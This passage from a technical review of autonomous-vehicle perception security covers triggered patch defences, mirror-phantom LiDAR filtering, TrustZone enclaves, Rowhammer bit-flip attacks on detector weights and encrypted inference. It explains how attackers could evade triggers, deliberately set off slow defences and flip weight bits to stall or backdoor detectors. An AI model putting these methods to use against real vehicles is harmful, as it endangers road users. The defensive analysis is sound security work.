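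Switching between modes is harder to schedule than either mode alone. If the alarm comes 30 ms into a 50 ms period, only 20 ms remain, so the robust detector cannot finish that frame on time. A parking-camera job may also still be using the GPU. A set of tasks can therefore meet every deadline in each mode but miss some during the switch, so ARES includes a formal schedulability analysis.

*ARES* reports up to 8.9 times the frame rate of its baseline and a 40.8 to 62.9% improvement in the acceptance ratio, the share of randomly generated task sets that the analysis shows will meet all their deadlines. The abstract does not name the baseline, but it is probably the certified detector running on every frame. It can't be the fast detector alone, because ARES uses that detector by default and switching to a slower one cannot raise the frame rate.

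If so, the figure of 8.9 depends heavily on how much of the test consisted of attacks. If the robust detector takes R times as long as the fast one and runs on a share p of frames, switching raises the frame rate by a factor of

R / (1 − p + pR)

With ObjectSeeker's measured R of 96.6, a factor of 8.9 means the robust detector ran on about 10% of frames. If it ran on 1% of frames, the factor would be 49, and at 50% it would be 2. Switching is therefore much faster than constant certified detection, but the robust mode may still be too slow for driving.

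### A trigger based on vanishing objects

AdROD shows how a trigger can work. Its slow mode randomly generates up to ten variants of the detector, each of which shuffles pixels within small blocks of the image differently. The attacker can't know in advance which variants the patch will have to fool, but the slow mode has no certificate of robustness.

The trigger uses a Kalman filter to track each detected object. Real objects usually leave the picture gradually, by shrinking into the distance or passing behind something, whereas a patch makes an object vanish suddenly. If a tracked object disappears without shrinking and stays missing for three frames, AdROD runs the variants one after another until one detects it.

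On a Jetson AGX Xavier, watching for vanished objects adds only 3% to the detector's running time, and the system processes 68.7 frames a second. Under attack, the system takes an average of 5.08 times as long as the unprotected detector and processes 13.9 frames a second. Running all ten variants constantly takes 13.1 times as long as the unprotected detector and reduces the rate to 5.4 frames a second.

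In the outdoor stop-sign test, the attack succeeded in 5.8% of frames against the triggered defence and 2.5% against the constant one. Protection was weaker in recordings from another vehicle, whose wide-angle camera made the sign look smaller. In those recordings, two versions of the patch succeeded in about 34% of frames against the triggered defence and 72 to 76% against an unprotected detector.

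### Changing which layers run

*Dynamic layer routing defense for real-time embedded vision* (2025) presents LeapNet, which uses layer routing to vary which layers of a single network run and which are bypassed. Changing the route makes it harder to tune an attack to the network, and skipping layers saves time. LeapNet-1 uses routing to resist attackers who know the defence and to avoid redundant computation. LeapNet-2 also adjusts the routes while the car is driving to maintain a required frame rate when conditions change.

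In road tests with a traffic-sign recognition system in a car, LeapNet maintained its frame rate under changing conditions. The evidence that it resists attacks comes from separate experiments on datasets.

The two aims can conflict. A network with ten optional layers has 1,024 possible routes, but if the processor has time for at most three of those layers, only 176 routes remain. An attacker who could slow the processor might therefore make the defence more predictable. The LeapNet researchers report that LeapNet-2 keeps its protection as it adapts, so the remaining routes may be varied enough in practice.

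### Removing mirror phantoms from LiDAR scans

*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) checks every LiDAR scan but holds back only the suspicious part. It looks for flat, upright surfaces that could be mirrors, then applies three physical tests. First, a reflected pulse must have passed through the mirror's outline. Second, the mirror is opaque, so a point that appears directly behind it cannot be a real object there. Third, the light reflects off the mirror twice, so a mirror that reflects a share ρ of the light dims the phantom to ρ² of its normal brightness.

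In recordings with real mirrors, phantoms were 14 to 17% as bright as other surfaces at the same distance. Dark asphalt can look equally dim, so MirrorGuard applies the brightness test only to points that seem to lie behind a suspected mirror. It usually confirms a phantom only after at least four observations.

On nine recordings of a car approaching a mirror at about 8 km/h, MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the phantom returns, and 98.30% of the returns it removed were phantoms. It removed 483 of the 22.9 million non-phantom returns. In simulated drives with Autoware, the unprotected car stopped for the phantom in all 20 attacks, while the protected car never did.

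MirrorGuard takes an average of 59 ms per scan on a server CPU and finishes 98.9% of scans within the LiDAR's 100 ms period. At ten scans a second, about 400 scans an hour still finish late. MirrorGuard needs no GPU, so it leaves the detector's main processor free.

Waiting for confirmation adds a longer delay. MirrorGuard holds back points in the direction of a suspected mirror and passes them on 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. On the recordings, it held back about 5% of each scan. A car at 30 km/h travels 6.1 metres in 0.73 seconds. Without the wait, MirrorGuard would still remove 94.92% of phantom returns, so the extra delay of about 0.6 seconds increases the share removed by only 1.4 percentage points.

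That seems a poor trade-off near a crossing. A pedestrian who steps in front of a suspected mirror is in the same direction as the mirror, so the LiDAR points showing the pedestrian could also arrive 0.6 seconds late. The car's cameras would still show the pedestrian on time. An attacker could put up a bright, flat board just to cause the LiDAR delay.

MirrorGuard also has less time to gather evidence at higher speeds. In simulation at 35 km/h, it missed the phantom in two of ten drives with the mirror at 45 or 60 degrees, because the phantom appeared in only three scans. An attacker can also weaken the defence by making the phantom brighter. At double the brightness, MirrorGuard removed fewer of the phantom returns, 89.3% on the real recordings and 81.6% in simulation. Even so, the simulated car did not stop in any of the ten drives at that brightness.

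### Testing the case for switching

The argument for switching has three premises: attacks are rare, the trigger is reliable, and the slow mode still meets the deadline.

Attacks may well be rare across all driving, but false alarms can also start the slow mode, and the saving depends on how often it runs. DetectorGuard could serve as a trigger because it detects attacks with about twice the computation of an ordinary detector. According to Xiang and colleagues, it raised false alarms on 2.4% of ordinary COCO images. At that rate, a camera at 30 frames a second would cause about 43 false alarms a minute. If each one started ObjectSeeker for a single frame, the average computation would be 2 + 0.024 × 96.6, or about 4.3 times that of an unprotected detector, even without any attacks. A particular car may also face frequent attacks, for example if it passes the same altered sign on every commute.

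No trigger is completely reliable, and a more sensitive one starts the defence unnecessarily more often. When AdROD waited for only one missing frame instead of three, the attack succeeded in 3.3% of frames instead of 5.8%, but almost every brief detection failure started the slow mode. Waiting for three frames takes 150 ms at 20 frames a second, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 metres. In simulation, the triggered version missed no stop signs at speeds up to 35 km/h and occasionally missed one at 40 km/h, while the version that ran constantly missed none. The triggered version missed more stops at 40 km/h when perception ran at only 5 to 10 frames a second, so a slow computer also makes the trigger less reliable.

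The weakest premise is that the defence can finish before the deadline. Under attack, AdROD averages 13.9 frames a second, or about 72 ms per frame, which meets the 100 ms deadline that Wu and colleagues use but not one of 33.3 ms. If none of the variants finds the missing object, AdROD runs all ten, which takes about 185 ms and misses both deadlines. This can happen when the attack is strongest or when the vanished object was a false detection. ObjectSeeker misses both deadlines by a wide margin on one GPU. Using fewer masks would make it faster, but when limited to less than about 20 times the computation of an ordinary detector, ObjectSeeker certifies fewer objects than DetectorGuard.

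Switching on a defence like AdROD only when needed is therefore reasonable at low speeds, where a briefly slower frame rate is tolerable. The published evidence does not support using switching to fit a full certified detector within a car's time limit.

### Attackers who avoid or set off the trigger

The simplest way to avoid AdROD's trigger is to keep the detector from ever detecting the object. If a parked van hides a sign until the car is within the patch's effective range, the tracker has no track of the sign to lose, so the slow mode never starts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also tested attackers who knew how AdROD generates its variants, which raised the attack's success rate from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. But those tests used the constantly running version, so they do not show how well the trigger resists an informed attacker.

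Flickering detections are another weakness. If a sign were repeatedly detected in one frame and missed in the next two, it would never be missing for three frames in a row. It would also never trigger the simulated car's stopping rule, which requires detections in two consecutive frames. A printed patch is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, and counting missed frames over a longer window would largely fix this weakness.

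An attacker can also trigger the defence on purpose to increase latency. If someone shows the car a picture of a stop sign and then covers it, AdROD may treat the sign as a vanished object. None of the ten variants can find the covered sign, so all ten run on each frame. AdROD eventually issues a warning and returns to the fast detector, but the attacker can repeat the trick. With ObjectSeeker as the slow mode, this could stall perception for more than a second.

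The fast detector could instead keep running at high priority while the slow one uses whatever time is left. *Contego* (2017), a framework for security tasks in real-time systems, follows earlier work by its designers, who scheduled such tasks this way and found that attacks took longer to detect. Contego runs its checks more often when it detects unusual activity.

A single GPU may not have enough spare time between frames to run the defence. At 30 frames a second, a detector that takes 17 ms per frame leaves 16.3 ms free, slightly too little to process even one masked copy of the frame. If the GPU can't interrupt a job, starting on a copy would delay the next frame.

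A second GPU would avoid this conflict and could check frames regularly, without a trigger. Wu and colleagues suggest such periodic checks for objects that the tracker never saw. If the detector takes 17 ms per run and the car travels at 50 km/h, ObjectSeeker would finish one frame every 23 metres, and AdROD, with its ten variants, would finish one about every 3 metres. The patch in the outdoor test took effect only within 12 metres of the sign. ObjectSeeker might not check any frames in that stretch, while AdROD would check about four.

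## Running the network inside protected hardware

The defences described so far run as ordinary software, so an intruder who controls the perception computer could switch them off. The intruder could also change the network's weights instead of using patches or mirrors. One response is to run the network in a part of the processor that the rest of the software cannot reach.

### What a trusted execution environment covers

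A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the main operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a data-centre version in which the hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys the main operating system never holds, and detects tampering with that memory. The hardware also signs a record of the software loaded at launch so that someone elsewhere can check what is running, which is called attestation. Simpler TEEs offer only some of these protections.

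If a detector runs entirely inside a TEE, an intruder in the main operating system cannot read or change its code, weights or feature maps. Keeping the weights secret would also make most of the latency attacks described earlier harder to design, because they required full knowledge of the detector. But cars of the same model are likely to carry the same weights, and a leak from one car would then expose all of them.

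A TEE cannot verify that the camera is recording a real scene. It also does not guarantee that the network runs on time, because the main operating system usually schedules calls to the enclave and could delay or skip them. Other programs can also slow a protected network by competing for the same hardware. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) therefore treats isolation in time as a separate safety requirement.

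Some information leaks through heat and power use. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) reports tests in which an ordinary program identified the workload on a workstation from temperature, power and clock-speed readings. Even without the GPU's power reading, it scored 0.842 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When other programs shared the hardware, the score for networks on the GPU fell to 0.582. The workloads were stand-ins such as small image classifiers, so the tests don't establish how much the leak would reveal in a car.

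### Switching between TrustZone's two worlds

TrustZone, the TEE built into many ARM processors, divides the processor's work between a normal world, which runs the main operating system, and a secure world, which runs a small trusted one. A single bit records which world the processor is in, and a special instruction switches between them. Programs in the secure world can read the normal world's memory, but not vice versa.

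In *DeepTrustRT*, Babar and Hasan (2024) measured how much time using the secure world adds on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small hobbyist computer, running the open-source secure-world system OP-TEE. Opening and closing a session took 19.8 ms, of which opening took 18 ms. The earlier time budget had only 13.3 ms of slack, so even one such session per frame would make every result late.

Sending a command within an open session took only 0.28 ms. A program that kept its session open could therefore avoid most of the delay, though it would still have to copy data in and out. Babar and Hasan's scheduling model adds the full 20 ms for every entry into the enclave, so it probably overstates the delay for such a program.

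### Fitting a network into 16 megabytes

OP-TEE supports 16 MB of enclave memory, while the image classifier VGG-16 needs 528 MB to run. Intel's enclaves had a similar memory shortage. Truong, Gallagher and colleagues (2021), in *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments*, found that unmodified networks ran up to 26 times slower inside one. Splitting the layers and compressing the weights cut the running time to between 1.09 and 2 times normal.

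Babar and Hasan also start by compressing the network. Their method removes weak connections, makes many of the remaining connections share the same weight value, and encodes the result in fewer bits. Earlier research used it to shrink VGG-16 to 11.3 MB with little loss of accuracy, but VGG-16 is an image classifier, and a small modern detector may have less redundancy to remove. Babar and Hasan measured timing and did not report how compression affects a driving detector's mAP.

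If the compressed network is still too big for the enclave, the program can send it one layer at a time. Each layer needs only its own weights and the previous layer's output, so the enclave needs room for only the largest layer. But a network with 16 layers then needs 16 visits to the enclave, which add 320 ms at 20 ms each.

An engineer can check in advance whether a set of such tasks will meet its deadlines. Suppose task i runs once every T<sub>i</sub>, which is also its deadline. It has L<sub>i</sub> layers and needs A<sub>i</sub> of computing time, and each visit to the enclave costs S. Its total time is

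C<sub>i</sub> = A<sub>i</sub> + L<sub>i</sub>S

The work that must be finished within any interval of length t is

h(t) = Σ ⌊t/T<sub>i</sub>⌋ C<sub>i</sub>

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Under earliest-deadline-first scheduling, the tasks meet their deadlines if h(t) + b(t) ≤ t for every t. The term b(t) is the time an urgent task may have to wait for a less urgent one, because OP-TEE cannot interrupt work inside the enclave.

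### Sending several layers at once

Babar and Hasan's main proposal, layer fusion, loads as many layers into the enclave as will fit on each visit. In one of their examples, an eight-layer network uses an enclave that holds 8 MB. The first six layers take up 7.2 MB and can go in together. The last two take up 4.2 MB, which leaves room for layers from another task. The network therefore needs two visits instead of eight.

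The table applies this to three tasks, with a cost of 20 time units per visit.

| Task | Layers | Computing time | Period | Total, one visit per layer | Total, two visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 290 | 700 | 450 | 330 |
| 2 | 6 | 270 | 1,500 | 390 | 310 |
| 3 | 8 | 290 | 3,000 | 450 | 330 |

In 3,000 time units, the first task runs four times, the second twice and the third once. Together, these runs take 3,030 units with one visit per layer, slightly more than the processor has, but 2,270 with fusion.

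The printed condition for fusion wrongly divides the saved time by t before subtracting it, which would reduce the demand of 3,030 by only about a quarter of a unit. The worked example correctly subtracts the full 760 units.

A more serious problem is that the formula for b(t) counts only switching time. An urgent task must also wait while the enclave computes the layers already inside, and fusion puts more layers in each visit. The example still works if the first task waits for an entire 330-unit network, since 330 + 330 is less than 700. In a busier system, a long fused visit could make an urgent task late even though the schedule passes the published test.

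### Results on a Raspberry Pi and a flight controller

In simulations, up to three times as many task sets met their deadlines with fusion as with layers sent one at a time. Fusion also reduced the number of switches. The largest reduction, by a factor of 11.12, was for Tiny Darknet, a small network with many layers that fit together easily. The factor was about 6 for YOLOv3-tiny, an object detector, and about 2 for randomly generated networks. *Optimizing Confidential Deep Learning for Real-Time Systems* (Babar, 2025) later applied fusion to tasks with fixed priorities and reported that up to five times as many task sets met their deadlines.

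The simulation settings listed in *DeepTrustRT* are inconsistent. Each network has at least five layers, a period of 50 to 100 ms and a switching overhead of 20 ms per visit to the protected hardware. Sending one layer at a time would therefore take at least 100 ms for switching alone, so no set of tasks could meet its deadlines. Yet the charts show this method succeeding when the processor is lightly loaded. The simulation must have used a different value somewhere, which makes the threefold improvement hard to interpret.

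On the Raspberry Pi, the enclave added 5.6 or 7 seconds to each YOLOv3-tiny result, depending on the method. At 50 km/h, a car travels 78 metres in 5.6 seconds. Babar and Hasan report these delays as about 16% and 19% of the task's period, which implies that the detector had roughly 36 seconds to process each image.

For a more realistic test, they added two object-detection tasks to ArduPilot, an open-source drone autopilot that already had 18 tasks to run on time. Sending single layers caused two tasks to miss their deadlines, but with fusion, every task met its deadline. The paper gives the period of the two detection tasks as 5, without a unit, so it is unclear how often they ran.

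The scheduling test also assumes a single processor. A vehicle's detector usually runs on a GPU while the CPU does other work, and the overhead of protecting it there depends on how the two share memory. The study offers stronger evidence for fusing layers over sending them singly than for running a car's detector in TrustZone.

Other designs put less inside the enclave. Some protect only a few layers, but an intruder could then alter the rest. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) keeps the inference code outside the secure world and adds a third environment with intermediate privileges. A small trusted program protects the weights and helps prove that the right network produced the result. The researchers built it on a microcontroller board, a much smaller computer than a road vehicle's detector needs.

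### Encrypting memory that the CPU and accelerator share

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the enclave to the GPU and encrypts the link between the GPU and CPU, protecting the weights and intermediate values throughout processing. But it is designed for data-centre GPUs with their own memory, whereas the CPU and GPU share memory on vehicle computers such as NVIDIA's Jetson series.

In *Tessera*, Naskar (2026) used administrator rights, without exploiting a software flaw, to copy every weight of three networks out of the shared memory on a Jetson AGX Xavier.

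Tessera is a circuit design that keeps the network's weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them on their way into the accelerator. The circuit uses a secret key and the address of each 64-byte block to compute random-looking bits, which it combines with the encrypted data to recover the weights. Because the address is known in advance, the circuit can compute the bits while the memory is still fetching the data. On a Jetson AGX Orin, computing the bits took 12.1 nanoseconds and fetching the data took 38.7. Decrypting only after the data arrived would cut throughput to 76% of normal, while Naskar projects that the parallel design would keep about 98.5%.

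That projection combines software timings with a simplified model of memory because nobody has made the chip yet. But the small block size is important, because a system that encrypts memory in 4,096-byte pages must fetch a whole page to read a 128-byte piece of a network, which is 32 times as much data.

Tessera keeps the weights secret but does not protect them from changes. If an attacker flips a bit of the encrypted data, the same bit of the decrypted weight flips, and the circuit raises no alarm. Naskar considers this the most important gap to close before anyone uses the design in a product.

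Detecting tampering with memory requires storing extra data to check against. Stoian, Aimoniotis and colleagues report in *Efficient Memory Encryption for Neural Network Accelerators* that Intel's enclaves store a 56-bit counter and a 56-bit authentication code for each block of memory, which adds 22% to the storage for 64-byte blocks. *SeDA* (2025) identifies the extra memory traffic for such checks as one of the two main overheads of protecting an accelerator, along with the encryption hardware.

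Stoian and colleagues propose keeping one counter and one code for each tensor (a large array, such as one layer's weights), because a network always reads a tensor in full. By the same arithmetic, a network with 200 tensors would need only 2.8 kilobytes of check data, which could stay on the chip. But the accelerator would have to read a whole tensor before it could check that the weights were intact, and the proposal includes no measurements.

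Vehicle computers can also use secure boot, which checks software signatures at start-up. The check takes time before the drive but none during it, and it cannot detect later changes in memory. The same is true of attestation at launch. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), a study of attacks on collaborative perception, argues that attestation is too slow for real-time communication. That objection applies more to proofs attached to individual messages than to a single check at start-up.

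### Flipping bits without permission

Access controls do not stop every change to memory. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads its own memory so intensively that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another program. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first such attack on a graphics card's own memory, which flipped up to eight bits on an NVIDIA A6000. A single flip cut one network's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

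Flipped bits can also delay perception. *Bit Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* describes an attack on the detector's last layer, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, so changing a few of them can raise the confidence of empty boxes across the image. In the strongest case, 31 flips increased the number of candidates entering NMS from 125 to 38,457 and the average latency from 3.5 to 71.6 ms. On driving images, 6 to 31 flips added 5 to 17 ms, depending on the version of YOLO. A 17 ms delay would exceed the 13.3 ms of slack in the earlier time budget.

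Unlike a pattern on a wall, this change affects every frame until the computer reloads the weights, though an admission cap would still limit the delay. The researchers chose which bits to flip but did not carry out the physical attack on memory. The number of boxes also cannot explain the variation in their timings, since YOLOv4 had slightly more candidates than YOLOv3 but took only 6.4 ms.

Error-correcting memory is the standard remedy. It stores extra bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. *GPUThor* (2026) describes a stronger attack on four workstation cards that produced 387 double flips, which the hardware could detect but not repair, and two triple flips, which it missed. Even a detected error can stop the computer. According to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, the attack forced an A6000 with error correction to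 reset about once every two hours, ending every program on the GPU. In a car, such a reset would interrupt perception instead of corrupting its output.

These cards use a different type of memory from Jetson computers. The test closest to a vehicle's shared memory is *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026), which used an Intel desktop processor with a built-in GPU. A program on the CPU altered the weights after the computer had loaded them but before the GPU used them. The altered networks gave the attacker's chosen label to 88.9% of images containing a trigger pattern, while average accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92% to 86%. The networks classified tiny images, and the attacker had to be able to pause the victim's program. *BridgeHammer* leaves Jetson computers to future work.

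### Checking weights at start-up, by layer or by frame

A program can detect altered weights by computing a hash, a short value that changes if any bit changes, and comparing it with a stored one. Wang, Roy and Fei do this once, just before the first image. Hashing 24.3 MiB of weights took 206 ms, about six frame periods at 30 frames a second, so the check could not run between frames.

If a CPU core were free, it could hash the detector nearly five times a second while the GPU ran it, and would detect a change within about 0.4 seconds. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes hashing on the GPU instead to make frequent checks faster, but in a car this would take GPU time from the detector.

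The hashing program also needs protection. It suits a small enclave much better than the detector does, because it needs little memory of its own and TrustZone's secure world can read the normal world's memory. It would have to run in short steps to avoid delaying other tasks.

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, check each layer's weights as the processor loads them. Their method divides the weights, which are 8-bit numbers, into groups and adds up each group to get a sum M. It then stores two bits:

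⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

Flipping the top bit of a weight changes M by 128, which always changes the second of these bits. For example, if M falls from 300 to 172, the bits change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1 and no longer match the stored copy. Two flips in opposite directions could cancel out, so the method uses a secret key to choose which weights get a negative sign, and it builds each group from weights that are far apart.

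The method detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 bit flips. It sets every weight in a damaged group to zero. This raised the accuracy of an attacked image classifier from 0.18% to between 61 and 66%, compared with 70% before the attack. Smaller groups gave better results but required more stored bits. Flips in the lower bits of a weight can escape the check, although an attacker would need more of them to do the same damage.

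*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to repair the weights exactly. It hides error-correcting data in the least important bits of layers that tolerate small changes. A secret key spreads neighbouring weights across different correction groups, so an attack on one area does not overwhelm any single group. After 500 chosen bit flips, an image classifier's accuracy was 10.1%, and the repair restored it to 94.9%. The method assumes the layers holding the correction data remain undamaged, but an attacker might target those too.

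| Check | When it runs | Cost | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting GPU memory (Lin and colleagues) | At every memory access | Up to 10% slower | Measured on a workstation GPU |
| Hash of all weights (Wang, Roy and Fei) | Once, before the first image | 206 ms for 24.3 MiB | Measured on a desktop processor |
| Group sums (Li and colleagues) | As each layer loads | Under 1% of running time, 5.6 KB of storage | Simulated processor |
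| Hidden check data (Rahaman and colleagues) | As weights load | No delay, 0.41% more chip area | Circuit design for a small accelerator |

The circuit in the last row detects flipped bits, but repairing them would take further work. Even so, the overhead of checking every layer looks acceptable, while a full hash is better suited to start-up or a spare CPU core. None of the figures comes from a vehicle computer running a detector.

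Checking the weights also does not protect the program that uses them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* that flipping bits in a network's compiled code can be an effective attack too, so a complete check would have to include that code.

### A perfectly isolated detector sees a projected pedestrian

A flawless enclave would prevent anyone from reading or altering a car detector's weights, code or feature maps, but it would not prevent attacks on what the camera sees. Even if the detector finished every frame on time, someone at the roadside could still project a life-size picture of a pedestrian onto the road.

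A realistic picture of a person can fool a detector even when the camera records the light correctly and the network works as trained. The network reports a pedestrian with high confidence, and the car brakes. Attestation would confirm that the right software was running, and every check on the weights would pass. Keeping the weights secret would not prevent the attack, because it requires no knowledge of how the detector works.

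The LiDAR could help, since its pulses would return from flat road where the camera shows someone standing. A program that compares the two sensors could detect the conflict, but it has to finish within the same deadline. If moving data in and out of the enclave uses up the spare time, isolation leaves the car less able to deal with this attack.

The result is different if an intruder on the car's computer inserts the same pedestrian into the image digitally. An enclave that protects only the network would still accept the altered image, because the change happens before the image reaches the enclave. TrustZone can also isolate devices such as cameras, so a system could prevent the change by sending images directly to the secure world. The system would also have to protect the object list on its way to the planner, or the intruder could add the pedestrian there.

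## Computing on encrypted or split data

A trusted execution environment protects a neural network that runs on the vehicle's own computer. Some designs instead send camera images to a roadside or data-centre server, whose operator could read them. Cryptography can let the server run the network without seeing the images, but the fastest published methods still take seconds to process each realistic image.

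### How long a car can wait for a server

A server could reduce the car's energy use or run a network too large for the car's computer. The main danger is delay, because the car keeps moving while it waits for an answer. EnergyShield, Odema and colleagues' offloading system, calculates how long the car can safely wait with its steering and acceleration unchanged.

The calculation uses a safety margin h, which is zero at the edge of a forbidden zone around an obstacle and positive outside it. The safe waiting time ν is the solution of

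√2 × L<sub>h</sub> × F × ν × e<sup>L<sub>f</sub>ν</sup> = h

F is how fast the car's distance, direction and speed relative to the obstacle are changing now. L<sub>h</sub> limits how much h can change for a given movement, and L<sub>f</sub> limits how quickly F can grow. The left side is therefore the most the margin could shrink in time ν.

EnergyShield rounds ν down to whole time steps and subtracts one, because its information about the car's position is one step old. With 20 ms steps, a ν of 105 ms gives a limit of four steps, or 80 ms. EnergyShield estimates the reply time from recent radio speeds and server queues, and sends the image only if the estimate is within that limit. If no reply arrives in time, the car's own computer runs the neural network in the next step.

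This fallback requires a computer in the car that can run the networks within one step. Offloading can therefore save energy but can't replace that computer, and a network too large to run in the car could only supplement the one the car relies on.

In a driving simulator, EnergyShield cut the network's energy use by 24% when the car sent a new image as soon as it had a reply, and by 55% when it always waited for the full safe time. With a program correcting unsafe steering, the car hit none of the four pedestrians on its route. But the safety proof assumes a stationary obstacle whose position the car knows exactly, and the simulator supplied that position directly. The savings also depend on the server. With server queues of 50 ms, energy use was 93% of the level without offloading, compared with 45% under good conditions.

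The saving is small in absolute terms. The network used 113.5 millijoules per image, or 5.7 watts at 50 images a second, so a 55% reduction saves about 3 watts. For an electric car that draws 9,000 watts while driving, that is about 0.03% of its power use. A robotaxi's computers use far more power and could save more, but they also have more sensor data to send.

EnergyShield protects the car from late replies, but the server still sees every image it receives.

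### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. For example, the server could combine an encrypted 3 and an encrypted 5 into an encrypted 8, which only the vehicle has the key to decrypt. Mann, Weinert and colleagues explain in *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference* that some schemes allow only addition or only multiplication. Fully homomorphic schemes allow both, which is enough to build any calculation.

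Many encrypted neural networks use a scheme called CKKS, which encrypts a long list of numbers at once, often 32,768. The server can add two lists, multiply them item by item, or shift the items. Encryption adds a little random noise to each list, and the noise grows with every calculation until decryption fails. After a certain number of multiplications in a row, the server must therefore run a slow procedure called bootstrapping before it can multiply again. *Orion* (Ebel, Garimella and Reagen, 2023) needed 351 bootstraps to classify one image with ResNet-50, a common image classifier.

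### Multiplying two numbers that neither side knows

Secret sharing splits each number into two random-looking parts, called shares, that add up to it. The vehicle holds one share and the server holds the other. To add two split numbers, each side just adds its own shares, but multiplying them takes some preparation.

The example below multiplies a pixel value x = 7 by a network weight y = 6. All sums keep only their last two digits, so 52 + 55 = 107 counts as 7. Before the image arrives, the two sides prepare two random numbers a and b and their product c, together called a triple. They split these three numbers too, so neither side knows them.

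| Number | Vehicle's share | Server's share |
|---|---|---|
| x = 7 | 52 | 55 |
| y = 6 | 81 | 25 |
| a = 4 | 71 | 33 |
| b = 2 | 15 | 87 |
| c = ab = 8 | 50 | 58 |

Each side subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. They exchange the results and add them up, which gives both sides d = x − a = 3 and e = y − b = 4. These reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random and the two sides use each triple only once. Since x = a + d and y = b + e,

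xy = c + db + ea + de

The vehicle calculates 50 + 3 × 15 + 4 × 71 + 3 × 4 = 391 and keeps 91. The server leaves out the final term, de, because it must be added only once. It calculates 58 + 3 × 87 + 4 × 33 = 451 and keeps 51. The new shares add up to 142, which counts as 42, the correct product.

ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion arithmetic operations per image, so preparing a triple for every multiplication would be a huge task. Many systems use homomorphic encryption for the multiplications and secret sharing to pass results from layer to layer.

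### Why comparisons take longer than multiplications

The linear layers of a network, such as convolutions, only multiply and add. The multiplications within a layer do not depend on each other, so the two sides can exchange all their values of d and e at once.

Between the linear layers, most networks apply an activation function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. To apply ReLU to a split number, the two sides have to find out whether it is negative without revealing the number, and neither side can tell from its own share. In the two-digit example, let 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1. If the vehicle's share is 52, the number is 7 when the server's share is 55, but −18 when the server's share is 30.

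The two sides must compare their shares secretly, piece by piece. The protocols in *Secure Neural Network Inference for Edge Intelligence* (Prins and Mann, 2024) do this with oblivious transfer, in which one side offers several messages and the other receives one without revealing which. These comparisons need several exchanges, and the next layer cannot start until they finish.

With CKKS, the server has to approximate ReLU with a polynomial, a formula made of multiplications and additions. Ebel and colleagues chose an approximation that needs 14 multiplications in a row, compared with seven for SiLU, a smoother activation function. Replacing ReLU with SiLU in ResNet-20, a small classifier, cut bootstraps from 37 to 19 and the running time from 618 to 301 seconds.

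NMS would be harder still, because it consists mostly of comparisons. To avoid revealing which boxes it had deleted, an encrypted version would have to compare every pair on every frame, like the fixed-time NMS described earlier. It makes more sense for the server to return encrypted candidates and the vehicle to decrypt them and run NMS itself. The vehicle would still need an admission cap against latency attacks.

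### Sixty round trips for one image

Suppose the vehicle and the server need 60 rounds of messages for one image, and each round trip takes 10 ms. The messages alone take 600 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 8.3 metres. Sixty rounds is not many, because even SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, has 29 layers that make comparisons, which would leave only about two rounds for each.

Faster computers would not reduce this delay. To fit 60 rounds into 33.3 ms, each round trip would have to take less than 0.56 ms. Prins and Mann measured 0.6 ms between two computers connected directly by a cable. Starting on the next image before the previous one was finished would give more results per second, but each result would still be at least 600 ms old.

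Homomorphic encryption alone needs only one round trip because the server does the whole calculation. Garbled circuits, another method that Mann and colleagues describe, also need few rounds. One side encrypts the entire calculation as a circuit and sends it to the other in one very large message instead of many small ones.

### Two schemes for connected vehicles

*A Secure Neural Network Inference Framework for Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2024) presents two schemes designed for vehicles. The first lets vehicles with limited computing power send demanding tasks to a cloud server. It uses multi-key homomorphic encryption, which allows the server to combine data that participants have encrypted with different keys. The second scheme, meant for real-time tasks, divides the work between the vehicle and a nearby edge server.

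The framework is meant to stop attackers from intercepting or misusing images and location data. The abstract reports "excellent performance" for both schemes in simulation, but it names no networks and gives no timings, so it is weak evidence that either could meet a detector's deadline. The separate scheme for real-time tasks also suggests that the encrypted cloud scheme is too slow for them.

Splitting a neural network between a vehicle and a server does not alone hide the image. Mann and colleagues exclude such designs from their survey because the designs offer no security guarantees. In a safer version, described in *PRICE* (2026), the local device computes a feature map and encrypts it before sending it to the cloud.

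Encryption also doesn't guarantee the answer is correct. In the multiplication example, the server could add 10 to its share and turn 42 into 52 without knowing either number. A hacked server could lower every confidence score in the same way, so the car would detect nothing on the road. The basic protocols assume both sides follow the rules. In *SONNI*, Sperling and Kulkarni describe an undetectable way to steal a network's weights when a third party's server does the computing, even with multi-key encryption.

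### Seconds to hours per image

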